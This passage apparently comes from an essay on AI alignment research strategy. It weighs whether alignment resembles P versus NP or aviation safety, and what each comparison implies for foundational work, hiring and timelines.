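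The comparison with P versus NP is the most favourable to foundational research. If it holds, alignment depends on an abstract advance that only a few people are trying to make, so most of the existing person-years would count for little and hiring more people for ordinary safety work would not help much. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* expresses doubt about this. Engineers usually make things safe by adding many layers of precautions and fixing faults one at a time, and the paper predicts that AI safety will resemble aviation more than cryptography, where one discovery can settle a question. However, it acknowledges that engineers could not have made aircraft safe without understanding how air flows, and that alignment may need a theory of its own.

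Someone who becomes convinced that alignment is like P versus NP should think foundational work is more likely to be necessary, which makes a larger group worthwhile. But they should usually also expect the work to take longer, and it may take too long for any group starting now to succeed, however large.
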